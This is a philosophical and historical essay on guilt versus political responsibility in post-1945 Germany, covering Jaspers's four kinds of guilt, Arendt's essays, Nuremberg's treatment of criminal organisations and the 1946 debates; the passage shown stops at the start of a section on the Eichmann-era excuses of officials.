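# Guilt and political responsibility for collective wrongdoing, from Jaspers and Arendt to AI

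## The accusation against a whole people in 1945

Guilt and political responsibility are different grounds on which people may have to answer for a great wrong. Guilt is legal or moral blame for a person's own act or omission. Political responsibility means answering, as a member of a community, for what others do in its name. The same person often bears both, but a person can bear one without the other. For example, a taxpayer born after a war may help pay reparations for it, although nobody blames her for the war.

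The modern debate about this difference began in Germany after its unconditional surrender on 8 May 1945, which ended the Second World War in Europe. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided the country into four occupation zones. Allied soldiers had just liberated the concentration camps, and many people outside Germany, and a few inside it, charged the Germans with collective guilt, the claim that all members of a people are guilty of a wrong because they belong to it. The philosopher Karl Jaspers, whom the Nazis had banned from teaching, and his former student Hannah Arendt, who had escaped to New York, both rejected this claim, but neither concluded that everyone except the criminals was free of responsibility. Later writers applied their distinction to the atomic bomb and to global poverty. It also bears on the companies and countries that build dangerous AI systems,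 though few authors have applied it to them.

### Three German words and four Germans

Some of the trouble came from the German vocabulary. *Schuld* means both guilt and debt. A murderer has *Schuld*, and someone who owes money to a bank has *Schulden*. *Haftung* is legal liability, the duty to make good a loss or bear a cost. *Verantwortung*, which contains the word for "answer", is responsibility, the duty to account for what happened or ensure that things go better.

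*Haftung* (liability) does not always require *Schuld* (guilt). Under fault-based liability, people pay only for damage they caused intentionally or carelessly. Under strict liability, they pay even if they did nothing wrong. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls someone, however good the cage was. Somebody has to bear the loss, and courts make the keeper bear it without blaming him. Similarly, one can hold that a whole population must pay for what its state did without holding that its members are criminals.

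Hardly anyone in 1945 heard it that way. *Nationales Stigma und persönliche Schuld* (Wolbring 2009) follows the German debate through the newspapers and speeches of the time, and one of its examples shows the two senses of *Schuld* in conflict. In January 1946 the pastor Martin Niemöller, who had spent years in Dachau as a political prisoner, told students in Erlangen that the murdered Jews stood on the German people's *Schuldkonto*, its account of guilt, or of debt. He meant it as a call to repent. Franz Josef Schöningh answered in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the world would take such a confession as a political and legal one and would go on talking about reparations. This was a practical concern that winter, when Germans were worried about food rations and the dismantling of factories.

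Four invented Germans will help test the theories: an official who signs deportation orders, a railway clerk who schedules the trains, a citizen who voted against Hitler and then kept silent, and a child born in 1940. Most people would say that the official is clearly guilty, that the guilt of the clerk and the silent citizen is arguable, and that the child is not guilty, but strict liability need not decrease in that order, or at all.

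### What the occupiers said, and what Germans heard

In the summer of 1945 the Americans put up posters at busy spots in every town of their zone. James Stern, a writer travelling as a civilian for the American army, watched people look at them in the spa town of Bad Nauheim. The first poster had the words "Whose guilt?" above photographs of corpses and starved children. Its replacement had sharper photographs and, instead of the question, the words "These shameful deeds: your guilt." Stern saw people stand silently for a while and then walk off. Most of them were women and old men, and Wolbring points out that these were the adults with the least direct part in the crimes.

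Eugen Kogon, a former prisoner in Buchenwald who wrote an early study of the SS, called the result a fiasco. He thought the shock of being told they were all complicit had made people defend themselves without stirring their consciences. Others thought the charge was true. Three days after the surrender, the Swiss psychoanalyst C. G. Jung told a Zurich newspaper that for a psychologist collective guilt was a fact, and that one should not distinguish between Nazis and opponents of the regime.

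The historian Norbert Frei argued in 1997 that the Allies themselves did not hold this doctrine. He found no official document of the victorious powers that asserted it, only some shrill voices in the wartime press that soon fell quiet. In his view, Germans largely attributed the charge to the Allies and then indignantly refuted it. He read their vehemence as an indirect admission that the whole society had been entangled in Nazism. He also thought the charge was useful to them, since a people that had suffered an outrageous accusation could more easily justify amnesties, obstruct further prosecutions and ask for the release of men whom Allied courts had convicted.

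Wolbring accepts that the official documents contain no such charge, and notes that American representatives, including Robert Jackson, the chief prosecutor at Nuremberg, publicly disclaimed it. But she objects that Germans still encountered the accusation on the posters and in the *Neue Zeitung*, a newspaper published by the American military authorities. In October 1945 the Norwegian novelist Sigrid Undset wrote there that the German mentality was beyond re-education. Stern's notes also mention that he and his colleagues argued about collective guilt, so the term was in use among the occupiers. Frei seems right about law and policy, but the army that governed the zone had hung the words "your guilt" in every town, and it is hard to argue that the Germans who read them invented the accusation.

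Wolbring proposes that the phrase "collective guilt" covered both guilt and stigma. Guilt comes from an act, exists whether or not anyone finds out, and can end in punishment or forgiveness. A stigma comes from the judgement of others, marks every member of the nation, and does not go away when an individual confesses. Theodor Heuss, the first president of West Germany, came close to this distinction in 1949 when he rejected collective guilt and spoke of collective shame. Group interviews by the Frankfurt Institute for Social Research in 1950 and 1951 fit her reading, because participants put more feeling into fighting the collective charge than into evading their own guilt. The interviews also fit Frei's reading, because people who found the charge a convenient grievance would have reacted just as strongly.

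German opinion was less uniform than the stories of stubborn silence suggest. In December 1946 the American military government, OMGUS (1946), surveyed 3,005 people in its zone. Sixty-three per cent thought the German people were at least partly to blame for the acts of the Hitler regime because they had supported it. Only 28 per cent blamed the Germans for the outbreak of the war, and 83 per cent believed that both sides had committed many crimes. OMGUS combined seven questions into a score for rejecting collective guilt, but the score is doubtful because some of the questions, such as whether the Versailles Treaty was a cause of the war, measure opinions about history. The 63 per cent figure is more informative because those who agreed were blaming Germans for something they had done, and did not have to believe that being German was enough to make a person blameworthy.

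Denazification, the purge of Nazis from public life, also judged people individually, at least in the western zones, where the authorities tried to establish how deeply each person had been involved. A law of March 1946 for three states in the American zone set penalties for each type of offence. The Soviet authorities blamed capitalism for Nazism and gave priority to changing the economic structure.

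### The Stuttgart Declaration

The best-known German confession came from the Protestant churches. Their new governing council met representatives of the world ecumenical movement in Stuttgart on 18 and 19 October 1945 and gave them a statement. The evening before the meeting, Niemöller, one of the council's eleven or so church leaders and lay members, had preached that the church could not leave the guilt to the Nazis. In the statement, the Council of the Protestant Church in Germany (1945) placed itself with the German people in "a community of guilt". Another English version, *Text of the Stuttgart Declaration* (2021), has "a solidarity of guilt", which suggests something milder, a decision to stand with the guilty and share their burden.

 

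"We" first means Germans, who have brought endless suffering on many peoples, and then churchmen, who are rather flatteringly said to have fought for long years against the spirit of National Socialism. They accuse themselves of too little courage, prayer, faith and love. The statement does not mention the Jews. Wolbring judges the admission a small one, closer to regret at not having resisted harder than to a confession of having taken part or looked away. Many Protestants still thought it went too far, and some of Niemöller's listeners in Erlangen heckled him. He answered critics by insisting that he was asking each person to recognise a personal guilt, and that he did not want to make the church a prosecutor for the victors.

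### How Nuremberg limited group guilt

The Allies came closest to group guilt in law at Nuremberg, where the International Military Tribunal tried the leading Nazis and gave judgment in the autumn of 1946. Its charter allowed it to declare an organisation criminal. Other courts could then try people for membership alone, without reconsidering whether the organisation was criminal, and an occupation law of December 1945 allowed any punishment up to death. The judges called this a "far reaching and novel procedure" that might produce great injustice, and they limited it on the principle that "criminal guilt is personal".

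The Nuremberg judges reasoned that a criminal organisation resembles a conspiracy: its members must be bound together for a common purpose, and the group must be connected to the crimes. Because declaring an organisation criminal would establish its members' criminality, the declaration had to exclude people who knew nothing of its criminal purposes or acts and people whom the state had drafted into membership, unless they had personally taken part in the crimes. It also excluded anyone who had left before the war began on 1 September 1939. The judges ruled as follows.

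| Organisation | Declared criminal? | Limits or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership Corps (the Nazi Party's official hierarchy) | Yes | Reaches down to local group leaders; omits the cell and block leaders below them |
| Gestapo and SD (secret police and party intelligence service) | Yes | Omits Gestapo staff with purely clerical, stenographic or janitorial tasks |
| SS | Yes | Omits conscripts who had no choice and committed no such crimes |
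| SA (storm troopers) | No | Members did not generally take part in, or even know of, the war crimes |
| Reich Cabinet | No | Never met after 1937; small enough for individual trials |
| General Staff and High Command | No | About 130 officers who held high posts but formed no group that anyone could knowingly join |

The requirement that membership be voluntary excluded fewer people than it might seem. Many civil servants had been transferred into the security police, and their lawyers argued that the transfers were compulsory. The International Military Tribunal replied that they could have resigned, though they would have lost their posts and perhaps fallen into official disfavour, and counted them as volunteers. Whole veterans' associations had been transferred into the SA without their members' knowledge, but the Tribunal still treated SA membership as generally voluntary because there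 was little sign that these members had protested.

Knowledge was also easier to establish than one might expect. The judges inferred from the scale of the SS's crimes that these "must have been widely known". They left open how a later court should decide what a particular member knew. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of the Trials of War Criminals* (1949), courts mostly inferred this from the person's rank, position and duties. Those facts are sensible evidence, but relying on them brings back much of the inference from membership.

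Under this rule, the liability of the four Germans depends on what they joined as well as what they did. The official can stand trial for the orders he signed, and also for membership if he served in the Gestapo. The railway clerk belonged to none of the accused organisations, so he could be convicted only for his own acts, though his timetables may have contributed more to the deportations than many SS men did. Neither the silent citizen nor the child could be charged. The judges made no declaration against the generals, but they said that many had taken part in the crimes or "sat silent and acquiescent", and wanted the guilty ones tried individually.

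### Mann against Macdonald

A court can stop at guilt, but in the spring of 1945 two writers were already arguing over whether there was a responsibility beyond it. The novelist Thomas Mann, who had left Germany in 1933 and become an American citizen, wrote that nobody could ask the abused nations of Europe to distinguish between Nazism and the German people. He added that if Germany exists as a historical entity, then so does responsibility, "quite independent of the precarious concept of guilt". The New York newspaper *PM* reprinted the piece in March, in an issue that also carried a report from the front by its editor Max Lerner. Lerner had met German farmers sheltering from the rain, among them a man of 87 and a baby a few weeks old, and had asked them whether they were guilty. They said they had yielded to force, and he left heartsick at their "moral callousness".

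Macdonald (1945), in *The responsibility of intellectuals*, attacked both men in his magazine *politics*. He answered the other man with sarcasm, remarking that the baby apparently lacked a sense of responsibility for Hitler too. Against Mann he argued that if being born into a nation by itself makes a person morally responsible for what that nation did, then Mann, a German who writes in German, is as guilty as the farmers he judges.

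Macdonald's argument depends on two words that Mann had not used in that sentence. Macdonald wrote "morally responsible" and concluded "guilty", although Mann had just set guilt aside. If responsibility here means *Haftung*, a shared liability for what Germany did, Mann's claim condemns nobody for being born German. But Mann invited the misreading. A few lines earlier he had called the Germans' lack of a sense for evil "criminal", which implies guilt, and he never explained what his other kind of responsibility would oblige anyone to do. Macdonald was also right to distrust the "historical entity". *Approaches to the "German Problem"* (Arendt, 1945) criticized experts who were turning the war back into a contest of nations, in which "peoples rather than governments" are defeated.

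Mann did not exempt himself. In a radio address a few days after the surrender, he spoke of "our disgrace" and said that it touched everything German, including everyone who had ever written in the language. So he accepted the consequence that Macdonald had presented as absurd, though by then he was talking about disgrace, which differs from both liability and guilt.

Separating guilty Germans from innocent ones by their conduct also raises difficulties. In April 1945 the British publisher Victor Gollancz argued that Buchenwald proved the Germans were not all guilty, since the Nazis had persecuted hundreds of thousands of them for resisting. Chung, in *Mutual-Turning in German Vergangenheitsbewältigung*, asks what this argument implies about Germans who neither resisted nor suffered. If Germans must have resisted to be cleared, someone who voted against Hitler and then kept silent is still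 under suspicion.

Mann's and Macdonald's positions differ most sharply on the child born in 1940, because she belongs to the historical entity but has done nothing. Alfred Grosser, a young Jew whose family had fled Germany for France, went back in 1947 and told French readers that children and adolescents bore neither collective guilt nor collective responsibility. Chung readily accepts this about guilt but is less sure about responsibility, since children grow up. The child born in 1940 was 21 by 1961, and if she lived in West Germany, her taxes were helping to pay compensation to Israel.

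## Arendt and Jaspers separate the kinds of guilt, 1945–1946

In November 1944 Hannah Arendt wrote the essay now known as "Organized Guilt and Universal Responsibility", on why it had become so hard to say which Germans were guilty. *Jewish Frontier*, a New York monthly, published it in English in January 1945. The German text, which she considered the original and had dedicated to Karl Jaspers, appeared in April 1946 in *Die Wandlung*, a journal he helped to edit in Heidelberg. By then Jaspers had lectured to students on the same question, and he cited her essay in the book based on those lectures. Both denied that a people can be guilty as a people. But Arendt thought the ordinary idea of guilt no longer fit what Germans had done, while Jaspers thought people were using the word "guilt" for four different things.

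### How a regime organises guilt

*Mutual-Turning in German Vergangenheitsbewältigung*, Chung's study of German repentance, reports that Arendt started from what she took to be the central thesis of Nazi political warfare, that there was no difference between Nazis and Germans. As defeat approached, the regime tried to make this true by drawing more and more people into its crimes, until a German could hardly live without committing them or assisting in them. It also used false documents and witnesses so that nobody could show a clean anti-Nazi record. This suited the leaders, since people who expect to hang with their rulers have little reason to desert them. If the Allies condemned all Germans alike, they would be accepting the Nazi thesis. Arendt thought that some of those who denounced the "bad" Germans had taken over Nazi racial theory and merely reversed it.

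Arendt wrote that only someone who could look into the human heart could tell a Nazi from an anti-Nazi, and she remarked grimly that the one reliable sign of an anti-Nazi was that the Nazis had hanged him. She seems right about convictions, since a party badge or a forged file reveals little about them. But courts mostly try acts, and a signed deportation order is evidence whatever the signer privately felt. The more troubling part of her essay is about how many people had come to commit such acts.

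Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had built his organisation on the assumption that most people are jobholders and good family men, not fanatics or sadists. Arendt thought such a man would give up his beliefs and his dignity for his pension, his life insurance and the security of his wife and children, and would ask in return only that nobody hold him responsible for what he did at work. Akadem, a French website on Jewish culture, stresses in its study sheet on the essay how completely he separated public from private life. He could go home with a clear conscience because home was the only place where he felt responsible for anything.

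Arendt's example came from a newspaper interview with a captured official of the Majdanek death camp. He admitted that the staff had gassed people and sometimes buried them alive, but said he was only the paymaster and had not personally helped to kill anyone. When the reporter told him the Russians would hang him, he burst into tears and asked what he had done.

Arendt did not think the law could deal with the paymaster. Punishment treats an offender as a responsible person who can recognise his act as a wrong, and the paymaster apparently could not. Finding judges was also a problem. In the German text Arendt wrote that when all are guilty, "none can judge", while a current English version has "none can be judged". *Mutual-Turning in German Vergangenheitsbewältigung* prefers the German wording because the English sounds like an acquittal for everyone. The two wordings differ in meaning,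 since a society may lack people entitled to judge a crime even though the criminals deserve judgment.

Arendt's claim about the law goes too far. A paymaster who knows what the camp is for is complicit in the killing, and courts can punish an accomplice even if he feels innocent. But no court in 1945 could have tried everyone who had handled the wages, timetables and ration cards of a murderous state.

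Arendt separated guilt from responsibility in this essay, in a way that may surprise readers of her later work. She thought that relatively few people were both responsible and guilty. Many more shared responsibility without any visible guilt, among them the people in Germany and elsewhere in Europe who had applauded Hitler and helped him rise. A still larger number, the paymasters, had become guilty without being responsible in any real sense, because they had never thought they had to answer for their work. Arendt had also met Germans who told her they were ashamed of being German, and she had felt tempted to reply that she was ashamed of being human. She argued that if people took the idea of humanity seriously, they would have to assume some responsibility for every crime that human beings commit.

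### Four charges, four judges

Jaspers had lost his professorship in 1937. His wife was Jewish, and the couple had lived through the war in Heidelberg, so when he lectured there in the winter of 1945–46 he was examining his own conduct as well as his students'. Jaspers (1947), in *The Question of German Guilt*, went back to the American posters of the previous summer, whose message he remembered as "You are the guilty!", and asked what the words could mean. He found five possible charges:

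- You must answer for the acts of the regime you tolerated.
- You gave that regime your support.
- You stood by while it committed its crimes.
- You took part in the crimes and are criminals yourselves.
- You are an inferior nation, the scum of the earth.

Jaspers called the last charge false and inhuman, and thought the charge of being criminals was patently false for the overwhelming majority of Germans. He accepted the other three charges, but had reservations about all but the charge of tolerating the regime. He thought each German had to examine for himself whether he had supported the regime or stood by, and that a legal form of accusation would distort these questions. Together with the guilt of the actual criminals, the three charges he accepted gave him four kinds of guilt.

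| Kind of guilt | What one is guilty of | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Provable acts that break unequivocal laws | A court | Punishment |
| Political | The deeds of the state under whose order one lives | The victor, whom prudence and natural and international law may restrain | Liability: reparation, and loss of political power and rights |
| Moral | One's own deeds, including the orders one carried out | One's conscience, in conversation with close friends | Insight, then penance and renewal |
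| Metaphysical | Failing in solidarity with other human beings, as by surviving while others are murdered | God alone | A changed self before God, with its pride broken |

Jaspers's distinctions depend largely on who judges each kind of guilt. Courts and victors accuse a person from outside, while conscience and God accuse from within. A foreign newspaper may therefore say that a German committed a crime, or that his country owes reparations, but it has no standing to demand that he repent. Jaspers thought Germans should meet such a demand with silence, while remembering that they might need to repent. Friends can discuss moral guilt if each is also examining himself. Outsiders can consider a person's motives only so far as his acts and behaviour reveal them.

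Metaphysical guilt is the strangest of the kinds Jaspers distinguished. In a speech in August 1945 he recalled that when their Jewish friends were led away, he and others had not gone into the streets and screamed until the regime destroyed them too. They had preferred to stay alive, on what he called the feeble but logical ground that their deaths would have helped nobody. He did not think they had broken a moral rule, because morality may require people to risk their lives where something can be achieved, but not to throw them away. Still, he said, they were guilty of being alive. He argued that people sometimes feel an unconditional bond with those closest to them, so that they can live only together or not at all. They do not feel this bond towards the stranger next door, and Jaspers thought this was why they were guilty.

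Olson (2008), in *Metaphysical Guilt*, traces metaphysical guilt back to a 1932 work in which Jaspers listed guilt, death, suffering and struggle as "boundary situations" that no human life escapes. For Jaspers, both acting and holding back have consequences, so people cannot avoid guilt. Olson argues that metaphysical guilt therefore comes first logically, although people discover it through experience. It works like one of Kant's regulative ideas, an ideal that guides thought but that nobody encounters in experience. Olson considers this both its strength and its weakness.

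The weakness mattered in 1946 because, if everyone alive is guilty in this sense, a German could confess this guilt and feel that he had confessed to nothing in particular. Jaspers saw the danger and warned that knowing about original sin is not yet an insight into German guilt.

### A guilty people is "nonsensical"

Jaspers called it "nonsensical" to charge a whole people with a crime or to find it morally guilty. His argument rests partly on a distinction between classes and types. Whatever is true of triangles as such is true of every triangle, because triangles form a class. Terms such as "the Germans" or "the British" describe a type, which actual people fit more or less closely. Treating a type ("Germans are obedient") as a class leads one to condemn even a German who never obeyed anybody. Jaspers also argued that no boundary defines a people, because language, nationality, culture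 and common fate overlap without coinciding. For his German readers, he drew a comparison with the ancient charge that "the Jews" crucified Jesus, when the people responsible were a group of zealots with some influence at the time, working with the Roman authorities.

Unlike a people, a state has a definite membership, acts through officials, and can sign treaties and owe money. Jaspers could therefore hold every citizen liable for what the state did while denying that they were all guilty of it in any other sense. "A people answers for its polity", he wrote, and he allowed almost no exceptions. Hindenburg, the president who made Hitler chancellor in 1933, surely did not mean to ruin Germany, but he did, and in politics the result is what counts. People who warned of the disaster are liable too if their warnings had no effect. So are monks, hermits, scholars and artists, because they live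 under the protection of the state's order even if they care nothing for politics. Opponents of the regime must bear the consequences along with its supporters. Jaspers expected years of hunger and cold, but he insisted that liability as such "leaves the soul untouched".

Jaspers did, however, think that the moral and the political were connected. A criminal state needs a certain public atmosphere, and people create it through countless small acts of negligence, convenient adaptation and easy self-justification, none of which need be a crime. Someone repeats a slogan to avoid an awkward silence, someone else takes over the practice of a dismissed colleague, and after enough of this a government can do things that it could not have done before. The political conditions that earlier generations made also shape each person who grows up under them. Jaspers thought that Germans had learned over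 a long time to obey and to treat power as somebody else's business. Later in the book he even wrote of "a sort of collective moral guilt" in a people's way of life.

That phrase is in tension with his claim that a people cannot be morally guilty. The two are probably compatible if the habit is collective but each person is guilty for his or her own share in it. Jaspers came close to saying this when he added that moral guilt always burdens only the individual.

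### The ways of going along

The most detailed part of the book catalogues the moral failings of people who had committed no crime. The failing that has stayed relevant longest is that of people who joined or stayed in order "to right things from within". Jaspers reconstructed typical conversations with them. An officer explains that the army will deal with the Nazis after victory, since one does not ask who started a fire while the house is burning. The reply is that after victory the army will go home, and only the SS will still have weapons. A professor says that he and his friends form an opposition inside the party and speak frankly there. The reply is that the party allows them a fool's freedom on condition that they obey at once, that their fight is a mirage which suits the leaders, and that they are only helping to bury the German spirit they mean to save. Both men use a lesser-evil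 argument, the kind of defence that Arendt attacked after the Eichmann trial. Jaspers objected largely on practical grounds, because people who planned to reform things later had a reason to cooperate now, and the time for reform never came.

Another failing was living in disguise. Anyone who wanted to survive gave the Hitler salute, attended meetings and made false declarations of loyalty, and Jaspers asked who in Germany had never done so. He called this unavoidable but still counted it as guilt. That seems harsh, because we do not usually blame people for what they could not avoid. Perhaps he meant that people needed some disguise to survive, but each person chose how much to adopt and how soon.

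False conscience troubled Jaspers more, because the people who suffered from it had meant well. Many young Germans had thought they were living for a noble cause. Soldiers had identified the army and the nation with the state that commanded them, and had done or permitted evil out of patriotism. Jaspers accepted that a soldier who had stood by his comrades and committed no atrocity kept his military honour and could respect himself for that. But he held that being a good soldier did not excuse the cause, and that people are responsible for the delusions they succumb to. He was just as severe on those who had found some good in National Socialism, such as the end of unemployment or the absorption of Austria in 1938. He argued that the apparently good results of an evil principle are not what they seem, and pointed out that the jobs had come from rearmament and fraudulent finance.

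Jaspers judged ordinary conformity more leniently. By 1936 or 1937 the party had become the state and looked permanent, foreign governments were appeasing Hitler, and a man who refused a party badge might lose his profession. When and why someone had joined mattered a great deal, so each case had to be judged individually. But many Germans had refused and suffered the consequences, so nobody had an absolute excuse.

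Jaspers thought that everyone had failed through passivity. He wrote that powerlessness excuses, and that no moral law demands a spectacular death. But even people who submitted usually had some room to act, at some risk, for instance by sheltering a person in danger. Anyone who let such a chance go out of fear was guilty of that omission. He singled out November 1938, when the synagogues burned and the police failed to stop it. Every town had a military commander with the force to intervene, and the commanders decided that it was not their business.

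Jaspers wrote that the morally guilty are people capable of penance, who knew or could have known what they were doing. He put Hitler and his accomplices, whom he numbered in the tens of thousands, beyond moral guilt for as long as they did not feel it, and thought only force could deal with them. Oddly, this means that a person can escape moral guilt by having no conscience, and that the woman who gave a false salute is morally guilty while the worst offenders are not. Jaspers was describing a conversation that people have with themselves, and although nobody else can have it for Hitler, that does not make him blameless.

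### The official, the clerk, the citizen and the child

An official who signs deportation orders is guilty in all four ways. A court can punish him for the orders, he shares the political liability of every citizen, and he is morally responsible for signing them even if he blames his superiors.

Jaspers held that each accomplice should answer according to the extent of his complicity. A railway clerk who scheduled deportation trains is therefore criminally liable too, to a degree that depends on what he knew and how much his work contributed. The moral charge is broader, since it covers people who conveniently closed their eyes. If the clerk noticed that the trains came back empty and chose not to wonder why, he has reason to examine his conscience even if no prosecutor can prove what he knew.

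A citizen who voted against Hitler and then kept silent committed no crime, but his vote does not release him from political liability. His moral guilt depends on what he could have done. If he could have warned a neighbour and did not, he failed her. If he could not have done anything, he is morally clear, but he may still feel guilty for having watched and survived.

Criminal, moral and metaphysical guilt do not apply to the child born in 1940. She broke no law, faced no moral choices of this sort, and at the age of five could hardly have risked her life for anyone. Jaspers nevertheless wrote that all Germans without exception share in political liability, and she suffers the cold in the winter of 1946 as her parents do. His usual reason was that everyone in a modern state acts politically, if only by failing to vote, but this does not apply to a young child. She is liable only because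 she lives under the state's order and has to bear what happens to it. How long her liability lasts is less clear. *Mutual-Turning in German Vergangenheitsbewältigung* notes that Jaspers left out the generations born after 1945, although he did write that Germans must bear the guilt of their fathers. He also said that a peace treaty limits political liability and so ends it, while moral and metaphysical guilt never cease.

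Jaspers wrote in one sentence that liability varies with a person's participation in the regime and that the victor decides how it varies. He therefore did not treat the four as equally liable in practice, but he offered no principle for dividing liability. Philosophers have worked on that problem mainly since 2000.

### Liability in a prison

It makes sense to hold citizens liable for what their state does if the state belongs to them, but Nazi Germany did not belong to its citizens in any ordinary sense. Jaspers compared it to a prison, and wrote that it would be clearly unjust to hold the inmates collectively responsible for the outrages of the staff. He had evidence that escape from within was impossible. In 1944 the regime was still making more than 4,000 political arrests a month. Some fifteen million foreign workers had every reason to hate the regime, yet they worked for the German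 war effort as well as the Germans did, and nobody could show that they committed more sabotage. An uprising without leaders or organisation could only have led to scattered deaths that nobody heard about.

Jaspers answered that Germans were politically guilty of getting into the prison, because they had let such a regime arise. This fits those who voted for Hitler or helped him into office fairly well, but the citizen in our example voted against him. Jaspers also admitted that individuals usually can't decide whether liberty or dictatorship prevails, because everyone is born into a situation that nobody can change all at once. If so, a German who had fought the Nazis until 1933 and lost had not let the regime arise.

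The case of the foreign workers suggests a better answer, that liability comes from membership of the state in whose name the war was fought. They made shells under compulsion, as many Germans did, yet nobody would ask a Polish forced labourer to help pay Germany's reparations, because he was not a member of that state. Somebody must make good the victims' losses. If German citizens do not pay, the victims will bear the whole cost themselves or other countries will have to help them, and both are worse. On this view citizens remain liable under a dictatorship because their liability is strict, like that of the tiger's keeper. But it then does not depend on what they did, so Jaspers's talk of having let the regime arise belongs under moral guilt, for those to whom it applies.

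### Why should the victor decide?

Jaspers wrote that for political guilt "Success decides". When a war ends in total defeat, there is no court above both sides. The winner has staked his life on the outcome, and the losers have chosen to live when they could have died, so they must do and suffer what the winner wants. Jaspers took this from Hegel's account of master and servant. He listed "destruction, deportation, extermination" among the things that may happen to the defeated, but he was describing what winners have the power to do. He hoped they would restrain themselves out of prudence, mercy or respect for natural law. A victor who gives reasons limits his own power, and even a helpless opponent may reply to them. This was why Jaspers defended the Nuremberg trial, where the winners had chosen to charge individuals with specific crimes.

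All this explains who could collect from the Germans in 1945, but not why the Germans owed anything. If Germany had won, nobody could have made its citizens pay, but they would have owed their victims at least as much. The people owed the most, such as the Jews who had survived the camps, had no army, and a settlement between Germany and the Allies could easily have left them out.

Jaspers's last chapter contains the basis for a better account. He distinguished between helping anyone in distress because they are near and granting a special right to those whom the regime had deported, robbed, tortured or exiled. The duty to these victims rests on what was done to them, so it would exist whoever had won the war. An occupying power may still be the only authority able to set the amount owed and enforce payment, which is a good reason to let it do so.

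Jaspers's scheme also leaves nobody to judge the victors' own political guilt, because it makes the victor the judge. He thought that Britain, France and the United States had incurred such guilt after 1918, because they had the power to stop Hitler and did not use it. He recalled how Germans like him had watched in dismay as Britain signed a naval pact with Hitler in 1935 and France let him occupy the Rhineland in 1936. But he put this guilt on a different level from Hitler's crimes.

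### One word for four things

Jaspers wanted to prevent confusion, but he called all four of his categories *Schuld* (guilt), and that choice has caused more trouble than almost anything else in the book. When he is being careful, he explains that political guilt means only liability (*Haftung*). At other times he writes, in the English translation, that every German is made to share the blame for crimes committed in the name of the Reich. It is sad but intelligible to say that a five-year-old shares a liability, whereas saying that she has political guilt sounds like the charge of collective guilt that he set out to refute. Olson finds him absolutely clear that political culpability differs from collective guilt. Olson is right about what Jaspers meant, but readers have to keep reminding themselves that "guilt" here means liability.

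In *Collective Responsibility*, a 1968 lecture published after her death, Arendt (1987) defined guilt more narrowly than Jaspers had. She insisted that it is strictly personal and refers to an act, so people who say they feel guilty for the sins of their fathers are speaking metaphorically. By that standard, only the criminal and moral entries in the table are guilt. Political guilt is a kind of responsibility, and metaphysical guilt is perhaps closer to grief or shame, because Jaspers himself describes it as guilt for failing to do something that no moral rule required.

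Jaspers had a reason for using the single word "guilt" for all four kinds. He thought they had one source, and that people who separated them would be tempted to use the distinctions to excuse themselves. In his example, such a person says that political liability affects only his money, that crime concerns only a few others, that only his own conscience can judge his moral guilt and it will not be too hard on him, and that metaphysical guilt is some philosopher's crazy idea. Jaspers also thought that people who merely pay, without feeling that the debt is theirs, remain subjects who put up with whatever the government does. Feeling guilty makes them accept liability inwardly. He saw this as the beginning of political freedom, because people who feel answerable for their last government will want a say in how they are governed next.

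This psychological claim may have some truth in it, but it led Jaspers to say some things that his own distinctions ruled out. He compared being German to belonging to a family, in which one feels concerned by a relative's wrongdoing and wants to make it up to the victim. He wrote that he felt co-responsible for what Germans did and had done, in a way that was "even rationally refutable". The family comparison is a good one, but a thief's brother who returns the stolen money takes on a responsibility without being guilty of the theft. Jaspers described that attitude very well but had no separate name for it.

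### The letters of 1946

Arendt's husband, Heinrich Blücher, intensely disliked Jaspers's book. He had been a communist in Berlin before he fled, and in a letter to Arendt in July 1946 he attacked the book as pious and nationalistic. He thought that talk of guilt helped people evade responsibility, because Germans would stay preoccupied with themselves, now with the state of their souls, when they ought to be helping the people the regime had degraded. He believed they had to free themselves from disgrace, and he did not much care whether their souls were saved.

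Blücher had a point that Jaspers gives far more space to Germans examining themselves than to the people whom Germans had robbed. Jaspers ends with inner purification and the prophet Jeremiah. But he was less indifferent to the victims' losses than Blücher's letter suggests. He wrote that purification in action means making amends before anything else, and that Germans should tighten their belts to pay for what they had destroyed.

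Arendt made the complaint more politely to Jaspers on 17 August. She wrote that accepting defeat and its consequences was not enough. *Mutual-Turning in German Vergangenheitsbewältigung* reports that she wanted a positive political declaration addressed to the victims, for instance a constitution that renounced antisemitism and welcomed Jews back to live in Germany as Jews. This would have repaired the weakest part of his account of liability by giving the victims a role he had reserved for the victors. Jaspers replied on 19 October that he agreed completely, but he doubted that Germans could be persuaded to agree.

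Arendt and Jaspers differed more seriously about criminal guilt. Arendt objected that the Nazi crimes went beyond anything the law could deal with. She thought hanging Göring might be necessary but was wholly inadequate, because no punishment could be proportionate to the murder of millions. For her, this made the guilt different in kind from that of an ordinary criminal. The victims' innocence also went beyond the ordinary sort, because nothing they had done made any difference in the gas chambers.

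Jaspers was uneasy about Arendt's claim that the Nazis' guilt exceeded all criminal guilt. He answered that such guilt takes on a streak of "greatness", a satanic greatness, which he thought as unsuitable for the Nazis as talk of something demonic in Hitler. He wrote that these things had to be seen in their complete banality, and compared them to bacteria, which can cause epidemics that destroy whole nations but are still only bacteria.

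Arendt seems right that no sentence could match the crime, but the same is true of a man who kills ten people, since the state can hang him only once, and nobody concludes that murder is beyond the law. Jaspers seems right that awe at the crime can turn into awe at the criminal. The paymaster in Arendt's own essay, who weeps because he cannot think what he has done, supports Jaspers's point. In December Arendt told Jaspers that he had half convinced her. She agreed that one must resist making a myth of the horror, but she still saw a difference between a man who murders his old aunt and people who build factories to produce corpses.

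## The excuses of officials after the Eichmann trial, 1961–1964

Adolf Eichmann ran the office in Berlin that arranged the transport of Europe's Jews to the death camps. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Argentina in May 1960, and in April 1961 he went on trial in Jerusalem. Arendt offered to cover the trial for *The New Yorker*, according to the reference service EBSCO. The judges found Eichmann guilty on most of the fifteen counts, and Israel hanged him in 1962.

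The Jerusalem court had to establish what one man had done, whereas the posters of 1945 had accused a whole people. Arendt (1963), in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, complained that the prosecution kept straying from the case against him. A hundred prosecution witnesses took up 62 of the 121 sessions, and 53 of these witnesses came from Poland and Lithuania, where Eichmann had had almost no authority. She also thought the trial was unfair in one important respect, because former Nazis could not come to testify for the defence without facing prosecution themselves.

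Arendt's reports on the trial caused a furious row, mainly over her remarks about the Jewish councils that had dealt with the Nazis and her description of Eichmann as a thoughtless careerist. She replied in 1964 with *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, an essay that *The Montréal Review* reprinted in 2023. By then she was thinking less about Eichmann than about the many ordinary officials who had kept the regime running and the reasons they gave afterwards.

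### "I was a cog"

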